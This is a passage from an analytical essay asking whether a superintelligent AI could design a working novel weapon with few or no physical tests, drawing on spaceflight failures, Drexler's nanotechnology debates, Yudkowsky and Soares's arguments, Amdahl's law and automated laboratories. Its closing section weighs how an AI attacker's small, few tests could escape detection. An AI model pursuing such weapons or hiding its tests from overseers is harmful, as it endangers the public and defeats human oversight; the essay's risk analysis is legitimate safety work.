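Better calculation could also reproduce it. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) reports that a simulation including the chemistry of hot air calculated the flap's deflection to within 10 per cent. Its developers ran that simulation 13 years after the flight, when they already knew the actual deflection and had flight data to check their results against.

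NASA's engineers had considered the effect before the flight. Their data on it were too uncertain to change the prediction, so they allowed for a wider range of error instead. As at Hanford, the engineers knew about the danger but not its size, and the design had enough spare capacity to handle it. A superintelligence with a modern supercomputer could probably have calculated the size.

### Two first-time successes

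On 6 August 2012 NASA lowered the 899-kilogram rover Curiosity onto Mars from a "sky crane", a rocket-powered platform that descended slowly with the rover hanging beneath it on cords. Nobody had landed anything this way before. Engineers could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times as strong and the air pressure more than 100 times as high. They also could not help during the seven-minute descent, because a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth.

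The James Webb Space Telescope was too big to fit in any rocket unfolded, so it was folded up for its launch on 25 December 2021. NASA had counted 344 places where a single failure could ruin the mission, most of them in the unfolding. Over the two weeks after launch, the telescope successfully opened a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court and a mirror 6.5 metres wide.

These successes rested on a great deal of earlier work:

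| | Curiosity's landing | Webb's unfolding |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited parts and methods | Engines based on those of the 1976 Viking landers; steering method from the Apollo capsules; heat-shield material from the Stardust capsule; lowering on a cord from earlier Mars landers | Ariane 5 rocket, with more than 100 earlier flights |
| Tests of components | Parachute in a giant wind tunnel; radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet; touchdown with a test rover | Mirrors and instruments for about 100 days in a cold vacuum chamber; full-size sunshield unfolded repeatedly in a clean room; shaking and noise tests |
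| Time spent | Most of a decade, including a two-year delay | More than 14 years after its main new technologies passed review in 2007 |
| Never tested | The complete landing sequence | The full-size sunshield opening in a vacuum without gravity |

In both cases, engineers correctly calculated how separately tested parts would behave together in conditions nobody could reproduce. Curiosity's engineers simulated its landing many thousands of times with different winds, air densities and equipment errors. These cases are good evidence that a new machine can work the first time without a full rehearsal.

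But the component tests found serious problems. The first material that NASA chose for Curiosity's heat shield failed under simulated entry conditions, and engineers replaced it. Webb's sunshield tore in seven places when engineers practiced unfolding it, and a later noise test shook screws and washers loose from its covers. In 2018 an independent review blamed human errors for about 18 months of delay and $600 million of extra cost on Webb.

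Webb's controllers could also measure and adjust as they went. When switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's covers had rolled back, the controllers checked temperatures and the telescope's motion instead. When some motors ran warmer than expected, they turned the telescope to cool the motors. Controllers couldn't make such corrections to a device that has to work in a fraction of a second.

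### Failures of reasoning and missing facts

Human failure rates reflect many mistakes that a superintelligence would be unlikely to make. The first Ariane 5, in 1996, reused guidance software from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. A number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Running the same software in a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and switched off the engines in mid-air.

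SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times for three different reasons. In 2006 fuel leaked and caught fire because the salty air at the launch site had corroded a nut on a fuel line. In 2007 fuel sloshed in the upper stage until the rocket lost control. The chemistry of corrosion and the physics of sloshing were familiar, but predicting the first failure also required knowing the condition of one particular nut.

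The third failure, in August 2008, came from a new engine that kept pushing weakly for a moment after it shut down, so the lower stage ran into the upper one. This thrust did not show up in ground tests because the leftover pressure in the engine was lower than that of the surrounding air, which is absent in space. A careful calculation could have corrected the false reassurance from testing in the wrong conditions. SpaceX lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the next flight reached orbit eight weeks later.

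Other failures depended on facts that no one could have worked out from the design, such as the tears people made in Webb's sunshield while handling it and the exact conditions under which Curiosity's first heat-shield material broke down. A superintelligence could have suspected both problems, but someone would have had to inspect the sunshield and heat the material to confirm them.

These cases are too few, and too famous, to show what share of all failures better reasoning would prevent. If better reasoning prevented four out of five, the failure rate for the first flights of brand-new rockets would fall from 50 per cent to 10, and an attacker might accept that risk. But even the failed rockets had engines that their makers had already fired on the ground. The record is therefore much better evidence that designers can skip testing the whole machine than that they can skip testing its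 parts.

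## Can a designer avoid what cannot be predicted?

A designer has more freedom than a scientist, who has to explain whatever nature presents, including why copper is soft and which crystal a drug will form. Someone designing a machine that needs a bearing can avoid the kinds whose behaviour is hard to calculate and build another. This argument is the best reply to the objections raised so far, and the American engineer Eric Drexler has worked it out in the most detail. He is known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things with atomic precision.

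### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls the method exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him comparing it to the first stage of ordinary design, except that its purpose is to learn what future tools could make. His example is spaceflight. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large space rocket, but engineers understood rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

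The method has rules for rejecting designs, which Phoenix quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* from Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. They exclude any device that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Drexler says he aims only to find lower bounds on what physically possible kinds of device could do.

Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, explains why uncertainty is less of a problem for engineers than for scientists. If scientists have three theories about an animal's ancestry, at least two must be wrong, whereas car engineers with three workable suspension designs have three ways to succeed. Drexler adds that weather, crystals and the folding of some proteins are hard to predict because they arise spontaneously and nobody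 designed them to be predictable.

Proteins provide good evidence that a designer can avoid what cannot be predicted. In 1981 Drexler argued that engineers could design proteins before learning to predict how natural ones fold, because they could choose chains that fold unusually reliably. In 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and X-ray measurements matched the design to about 0.12 nanometres. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of natural proteins, came 17 years later. But Baker's group used a program calibrated to measured proteins, so the success did not come from physical laws alone.

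The rocket example does not fully support the claim about superintelligence. Engineers were right that some rocket could reach orbit, but that did not mean the first one would. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his analysis in 1903, but the first satellite did not fly until 1957, and half the brand-new rockets in Seradata's count failed on their first flight. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows advanced nanotechnology, but says the method tells us little about how soon anyone will have it. He guessed one to three centuries, though a reader replied that machine intelligence could make it much faster.

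### Heat, surfaces and friction

Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, reports criticism of Drexler's designs from two chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robert Silby said that molecules vibrate and bend and so would not behave like rigid machine parts. Rick Danheiser said that some structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist. So a designer who means to use only predictable parts may still choose an impossible one.

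The British physicist Richard Jones made the most detailed criticism in 2005, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. One challenge concerns thermal noise, the constant jiggling of atoms. A part with stiffness K, held at temperature T, moves back and forth by a typical distance of

x ≈ √(kT / K)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, it moves by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance.

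Jones accepts Drexler's calculation that the tip of a stiff molecular arm could stay within an atom's width of its target. He objects that the supports would wobble too, and that a complicated machine might not work even if each tip were steady enough. A reply, *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, points out that microscopes already position atoms precisely at room temperature. This shows that noise does not rule out precise positioning, but a microscope is a large instrument, not a molecular machine.

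Jones's point about surfaces is more troubling. Some small diamond clusters form a surface layer resembling graphite, but the software behind many designs treated a structure as stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was too distorted. The same reply gives adamantane as a counterexample. This ten-carbon piece of diamond, with hydrogen on its surface, can melt at 270 degrees Celsius and recrystallise unchanged. A designer could therefore choose surfaces like adamantane's, but would first have to know that the other kind rearranges.

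Friction may be the clearest case of a careful designer making a mistake. Jones says the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with simulations of moving atoms. Too much friction would heat the machine and make its surfaces less stable. But calculation revealed this error. Much of what Jones asks for is better calculation, which a superintelligence could supply, though he also wants frequent checks against reality.

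Drexler's supporters Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle respond in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They argue that if a molecular arm has a hidden flaw, engineers can replace it with another, and that the proposal fails only if every possible arm does. Jones replies on Soft Machines that each discarded option moves the field further from its goal of making almost anything. That matters less to an attacker, who needs only one device that works but has to find out which options to discard before building it.

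### Margins, backups and feedback

Engineers mostly handle uncertainty by allowing a margin for error. If predictions might be wrong by 10 per cent for unknown reasons, Drexler's advice, as Farnam Street quotes it, is to "add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on".

Aircraft designers use a safety margin. An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of a test A380 until they broke, at between 1.45 and 1.5 times that load. Engineers had slightly overestimated the wings' strength, but the wings were still far stronger than any expected flight would require.

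The same margin would not have helped anyone who trusted Yakov Frenkel's calculation of the strength of copper, which was more than 2,000 times too high for a soft crystal. To choose a margin, a designer must know roughly how wrong the prediction could be, and engineers learn that mostly from past tests and failures. For a new effect, there may be no past tests or failures to learn from. The Hanford reactor had enough spare capacity to overcome the xenon, but nobody had calculated how much it would need.

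Backups protect against faults that affect one copy at a time, such as a cracked part, but not against a mistake that every copy shares. The first Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance unit, but it ran the same software as the main unit and had already shut down for the same reason when the main unit failed.

Feedback can correct for some disturbances that the designer did not predict, and it can also control some chaotic systems. A thermostat can keep a room warm whether the cold comes from an open window or a thin wall. But a controller still needs a sensor that measures the right quantity.

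### Did GPS satellites carry two clocks?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a bolder approach in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI could sometimes skip the tests by taking its ten best guesses about how reality works and building a device that works under all ten. They compare this to GPS, whose satellites, they say, had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

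The real case appears to be a single satellite, NTS-2, which the United States launched in June 1977. According to *Introducing Relativity in Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, relativity predicts that a clock in such an orbit gains about 38,580 nanoseconds a day on a clock on the ground. Light travels about 11.6 kilometres in that time, so the effect matters a great deal for navigation.

The physicist Neil Ashby recalls in *Matters of Gravity*, a newsletter on gravitation, that some people doubted the effect was real. Engineers therefore gave the satellite a frequency synthesizer that could correct the clock, but left it off for about 20 days while they measured the clock's natural rate. The measurement differed from the prediction by 3.97 parts in a trillion, less than 1 per cent of the predicted shift. The Navy report *Stability Analysis of the Cesium Frequency Standard on Board Navigation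 Technology Satellite* states that the satellite carried two caesium clocks, but in Ashby's account the engineers prepared for either theory with a correction they could switch on.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the designers prepared for both possibilities, but the designers still used the switch to test the theory in orbit before relying on it. *Relativity of GPS Measurement* explains that technicians now set the clocks to a slightly lower frequency before launch, so today's satellites rely on the theory from the start. Ashby adds that controllers also steer the clocks to stay within a microsecond of official time, so feedback can remove errors that the theory does not account for.

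Preparing for every possibility also gets harder with each added unknown. NTS-2 had one unknown and two settings. Three unknowns with ten guesses about each would give 1,000 combinations, and six would give a million. A good designer might handle each unknown in a separate part of the device, but that works only if the parts do not affect one another much. The device could also fail if the right answer was not among the guesses.

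### Robots trained in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention robots, some of which learn entirely in simulation. Their developers often use domain randomisation, which covers a range of possibilities instead of a short list of theories. Each simulated run uses new values for friction, weight, motor strength and other properties, and an AI controller learns by trial and error to do the task whatever the values are. The developers then copy the controller to a real robot. If the real robot's properties and surroundings fall within the simulated range, the controller can handle them as one more variation.

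In 2018 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. The real hand averaged about 19 turns in a row, but only about one when trained without the random variation. In 2019 a similar system learned to solve a Rubik's cube. It failed 40 per cent of the time on fairly easy scrambles and 80 per cent on the hardest. It also coped to some extent with conditions that were not in its training, such as a rubber glove on the hand or two fingers tied together.

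Those failure rates are old, but a 2025 experiment also found that randomisation helps. Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained controllers for racing drones in simulation. Controllers trained without randomisation failed on real drones. More randomisation made them more reliable but slower. One controller could fly two quite different drones, though not as fast as controllers trained for each.

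These robots are good evidence that a simulation can be wrong in many details and still produce skills that work in reality. But the robots also use feedback to correct themselves many times a second, and the method has relied heavily on experiments. Developers build their simulations from measurements of real robots, and they know roughly how slippery or heavy ordinary objects are. For an unfamiliar material, it might be that nobody knows what range of properties to simulate.

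### Twenty steps or twenty variants

titotal objects that Yudkowsky's scenario has several stages, each of which the AI would have to model accurately, and that one stage beyond practical calculation would be enough to stop it. titotal thinks the chance of at least one such stage is above 99 per cent, but this rests on guesses about the individual stages. An AI could also choose a different plan.

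If a plan has twenty untested steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

The same arithmetic can also help a designer. If there are twenty independent variants of a device, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is again 0.9²⁰, so the chance that at least one works is about 88 per cent. Backups can also make the long plan more reliable. With two independent ways to carry out each step, each 90 per cent reliable, a step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan 82 per cent. With three ways, the plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time. This assumes that the backups do not interfere with one another, and that the AI can either run them at once or notice when one has failed.

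All these figures assume that each variant works or fails independently of the others, but twenty variants that come from one model will share its errors. In the table, each variant always has a 10 per cent overall chance of working, while the chance that the shared model is sound varies. If the model is unsound, every variant fails.

| Chance that the shared model is sound | Chance that each variant works if it is | Chance that at least one of 20 works |
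|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, twenty variants are no better than one. American weapons designers faced this problem when one mistake about ageing raised doubts about seven types of weapon.

Shared assumptions have the opposite effect on a plan with many steps. If all twenty steps depended only on one theory that was 90 per cent likely to be right, the plan would have a 90 per cent chance of success. A careful designer would therefore base the steps of a plan on the same well-tested theory, but the variants of a device on different ones.

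### Do weapons suit this strategy?

Drexler says a system is predictable when its parts are well understood, through calculation or testing, and its design limits the effects of changing conditions and insulates its parts from the outside world. The inside of a weapon can meet these requirements, but the weapon also has to affect something outside, which its designer does not control. Jones raises a similar problem for molecular machines, which would need a sealed interior free of stray molecules but would still have to exchange materials with their surroundings. In his experience with vacuum equipment, the connections to the outside cause the trouble.

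Weapons have failed before because of their surroundings. In January 1915 the German army fired thousands of tear-gas shells at Russian troops near Bolimów in Poland, with little effect, because the cold kept the liquid from evaporating enough. A better planner could have foreseen that from ordinary laboratory data. Living bodies are harder to predict. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, even though researchers have first tested them in cells and animals. That failure rate overstates an attacker's difficulty, because a weapon only has to do harm and doesn't have to meet a drug's requirement of healing without doing much harm.

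Opponents also respond to new weapons. In 1939 German magnetic mines sank many ships around Britain. That November the British recovered one intact, and within months they were fitting ships with electric cables that cancelled their magnetism. A reader of Heninger and Johnson argues that opponents who can measure and correct quickly can undo an intervention using much less intelligence than planning it took, unless the intervention disables them first, which an attacker with a surprise weapon would be counting on.

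Some weapons avoid most of these problems by being so powerful that details hardly matter. A large nuclear bomb would destroy a city in almost any weather, and nobody could adapt in time to stop the explosion. But its designers would rely on decades of tests for their design margins. An AI that kept to materials and mechanisms tested that thoroughly would have a much better chance of success on the first attempt, but its weapon would be much like existing ones.

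## Could a few fast experiments be enough?

An AI designing a new kind of weapon could not rely on decades of other people's tests, but it might need only a few of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares defend roughly this position in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that even a civilisation of brilliant minds "must occasionally wait for experimental results to come back", but they think this limit is much weaker than it looks because extra thought can replace many experiments.

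### Shopping and research

Yudkowsky and Soares compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes 1.2 hours, so it is only 2.5 times faster.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

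S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

Suppose physical testing takes 30 per cent of the time in a research project and thinking takes the other 70. Thinking 1,000 times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/1,000), or about 3.3. A ten-year project would still take about three years, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly shorten it further.

This sum assumes that the AI needs the same tests as people do, which is the assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. If thinking is 1,000 times faster and the AI also spends less time on testing, the results are very different:

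| Time spent on testing, compared with before | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.3 times |
| Half | 6.6 times |
| A tenth | 33 times |
| A hundredth | 270 times |

### Ways to test less

The supplement lists several ways to reduce testing. An AI might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once, combine several tests into one, or build equipment that works faster. As a last resort, it could make a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

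Statistics partly supports this. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 15 such tests is right 95 per cent of the time. This holds only if the tests' errors are independent. The errors in the Mark 14 torpedo's two depth instruments were not.

Combining tests can save even more. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples carries an infection. A laboratory could number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one pool for each digit by mixing the samples whose numbers have a 1 in that place. The ten results give the infected sample's number, so ten simultaneous tests replace up to 1,000. But the method needs a test sensitive enough to detect one infected sample among 500, and it would fail if mixing the samples changed the result.

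Neither trick helps when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Running tests in parallel makes a round of testing more informative, but the AI still has to wait for the round to end. Some rounds are also slow for physical reasons. Engineers can age a part faster by heating it, for example, but they have to assume that the heat doesn't change how it fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people run more experiments when they take little time or money. Software engineers run tests constantly, while the builders of space probes work hard to get them right before launch. The number of tests an ordinary project runs is therefore a poor guide to the number it needs. Still, the successful space missions relied on years of component tests, so the builders had mostly cut the expensive final tests.

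### Einstein and the genome

One of their historical cases is general relativity. They say the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun in May 1919, but that careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that it was right.

The Mercury evidence was very good. Le Verrier had reported the discrepancy in 1859. In November 1915 Einstein calculated it correctly from his new equations, which contained no number he could adjust to fit the answer. A rival explanation, a cloud of dust near the Sun, worked only if astronomers chose the right amount of dust. It should not have mattered much that the data were 56 years old.

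The eight years help Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so they must be counting from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. That prediction was 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure of 1.75. Einstein found the mistake by reasoning, without a new measurement, which supports their argument. But even Einstein had the wrong number for four years. Astronomers tried to measure the bending during an eclipse in August 1914, and might have exposed the error first if war and clouds had not stopped them.

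The 1919 results agreed with the theory less precisely than the supplement claims. Two instruments gave 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds, and a third, whose images were blurred, gave 0.93. Old data can evidently be better than new data. The wait did little harm because nobody was building anything that depended on the answer. But a designer who relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two.

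Their other case is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. The fastest progress came a little earlier, when the share of the genome in the public draft rose from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in roughly 15 months, ending in mid-2000. When the project finished in 2003, about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing, and researchers did not complete it until 2022.

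This is good evidence that clever people can make measurements much faster. There was still plenty of room for improvement, since a single modern machine can read more than 100 human genomes in about two days. But nobody could have deduced the sequence from theory, so laboratories had to read each stretch of DNA, and they did so several times to catch errors. A superintelligence might have invented the faster machines in 1990, but someone would then have had to build them and make them work.

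### Answers in old data

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that published research can contain an answer nobody has noticed. He was reading about Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up. Some papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and that their platelets (cell fragments that help blood clot) tended to clump too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

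In 1989 doctors published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Among those who had Raynaud's on its own, it lengthened the typical time before cold triggered an attack from about 31 minutes to 47. It did not help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson had found a good hypothesis without running an experiment, but doctors needed a trial to learn which patients it applied to.

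AI systems such as Robin, made by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, now do this kind of work. Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It searched the literature and suggested drugs, people tested them on cells from the retina, and Robin used the results to suggest more. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin did in hours the reading and data interpretation that usually take a research team weeks or months. But Robin needed more than one round of experiments, while Swanson had needed none, and results in cells do not show that a drug will save a patient's sight.

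Sometimes the data already exist and only a calculation is missing. In 2005 the ecologist Rampal Etienne published a formula for testing whether chance alone could explain the mix of tree species in a forest, but it took too much computing to use on a large scale. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz built a toolkit for exact calculations with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and how Claude then looked for problems outside physics that the toolkit could solve. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that applying the toolkit to an existing census of a forest in Panama showed that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the chance-only theory allows. Schwartz found that many of Claude's other connections were correct but unremarkable, and worked with experts in each field to choose better questions.

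All these discoveries depended on a large store of relevant measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the clearest AI breakthroughs tend to come in fields with strong existing data. Existing data would help less in designing a weapon based on an unfamiliar effect.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can already run some experiments around the clock. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tried 355 recipes for inorganic materials in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other chemists argued that the lab's software had misread the measurements and that the lab had made nothing new.

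Newer laboratories handle many more samples. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 different mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and had cut the cost by 40 per cent. Machines ran the reactions, but people still prepared and loaded the supplies. The programme took only six rounds, but it relied heavily on testing thousands of mixtures in parallel in each round.

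Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a laboratory at Northwestern University that received 20 million dollars from the US National Science Foundation in July 2026. Researchers will remotely request a protein with a certain function, an AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. The plan is to cover more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. Sina also reports that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory near San Francisco, which suggests that one leading AI company does not expect reasoning alone to be enough.

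Automated laboratories can still do only a narrow range of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Most scientists have no such laboratory, and many are accumulating hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. Hall cautions that the survey recruited people through online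 panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

A longer backlog does not prove that experiments set a firm limit, because many of the untested ideas may be poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not examine the ideas' quality. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which ten are correct, and time to test ten. If it picks at random, it will find one correct idea on average, while a perfect judge would find all ten. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that AI systems should choose what to try by its plausibility, its cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A superintelligence that could do this well would get far more out of each experiment than people do.

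### Three views of the limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary, lists five limits from the essay: experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws are fixed. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time. The essay's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists observed in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool.

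Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10, as MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) recounts. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, yet he expects them to speed up research only about tenfold. This is a large concession to the sceptics from someone who sells AI and expects a great deal from it. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold speed-up requires physical testing to take no more than a tenth of the time that whole projects take now.

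Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. The cars also improved with practice, but safety limited how quickly developers could increase the amount of driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor think new scientific knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers scale these up rapidly.

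This is a good argument about medicine and economic policy, but a weaker one about weapons. An attacker would not care whether an experiment harmed others, except where the harm attracted attention, and would not wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also argue that much practical knowledge is not written down, so an AI could not learn it by reading, and that point does apply to attackers.

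*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that despite these bottlenecks, AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In their simple model, this takes about 1,000 times as much research effort as today. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario still has AI research effort growing about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

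The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for slow experiments, but if the tests took a fixed time, no amount of thinking would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful tests. Robots could later run more of them. These expectations are reasonable, but they don't show that ten times as much thinking would be enough.

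MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not hold back average progress, because mathematics and computer science could advance much faster. That is true of technology as a whole, but it is little help if a weapon depends on one of the slow fields. Scenarios in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) show how much fields may differ. If AI took over every non-physical step, output in statistics and computer science could rise by up to 15 or 16 times, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), which stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) says that laboratory work holds back the gains in biology and chemistry.

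Even a tenfold speed-up would matter a lot for weapons. Los Alamos took about 27 months from its opening to the Trinity test, and a tenth of that is less than three months. But much of the wait was for reactors and factories to produce the plutonium and uranium, and no improvement in the laboratory's reasoning or testing would have sped up that production.

### What others could notice

The need for a few tests would protect the rest of the world more if someone noticed them. Large devices are the easiest to notice because they need factories, unusual materials and many workers, and testing them releases a lot of energy. An international network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. Seismometers around the world recorded even North Korea's weak first test, and a station in northern Canada later picked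 up traces of radioactive gas. Satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket launch.

A small device may leave much less evidence. It may be possible to test it in an ordinary laboratory, with equipment that thousands of other laboratories own, so an outsider could not tell the purpose of the tests by looking at the building. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing a treaty banning such weapons. Western governments began to understand the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ten years earlier, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

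People may also notice signs of a weapon but fail to act in time. In 1994 people living near a compound of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complained of foul smells, and police later found chemical traces of a nerve agent in the soil there. The cult still attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A superintelligence that needed only days between its first test and a finished weapon would leave investigators much less time.

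Running fewer tests makes detection less likely, but not impossible. If each test had an independent 10 per cent chance of attracting attention, a programme of 20 tests would have an 88 per cent chance of being noticed at least once, and a programme of five would have a 41 per cent chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because one suspicious event makes people look harder for others.

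Small tests are harder to notice, but they can miss effects like the xenon poisoning at Hanford. If a weapon depended on such an effect, its designer would have to either run a large test that others might see or use the weapon for the first time with that part untested.
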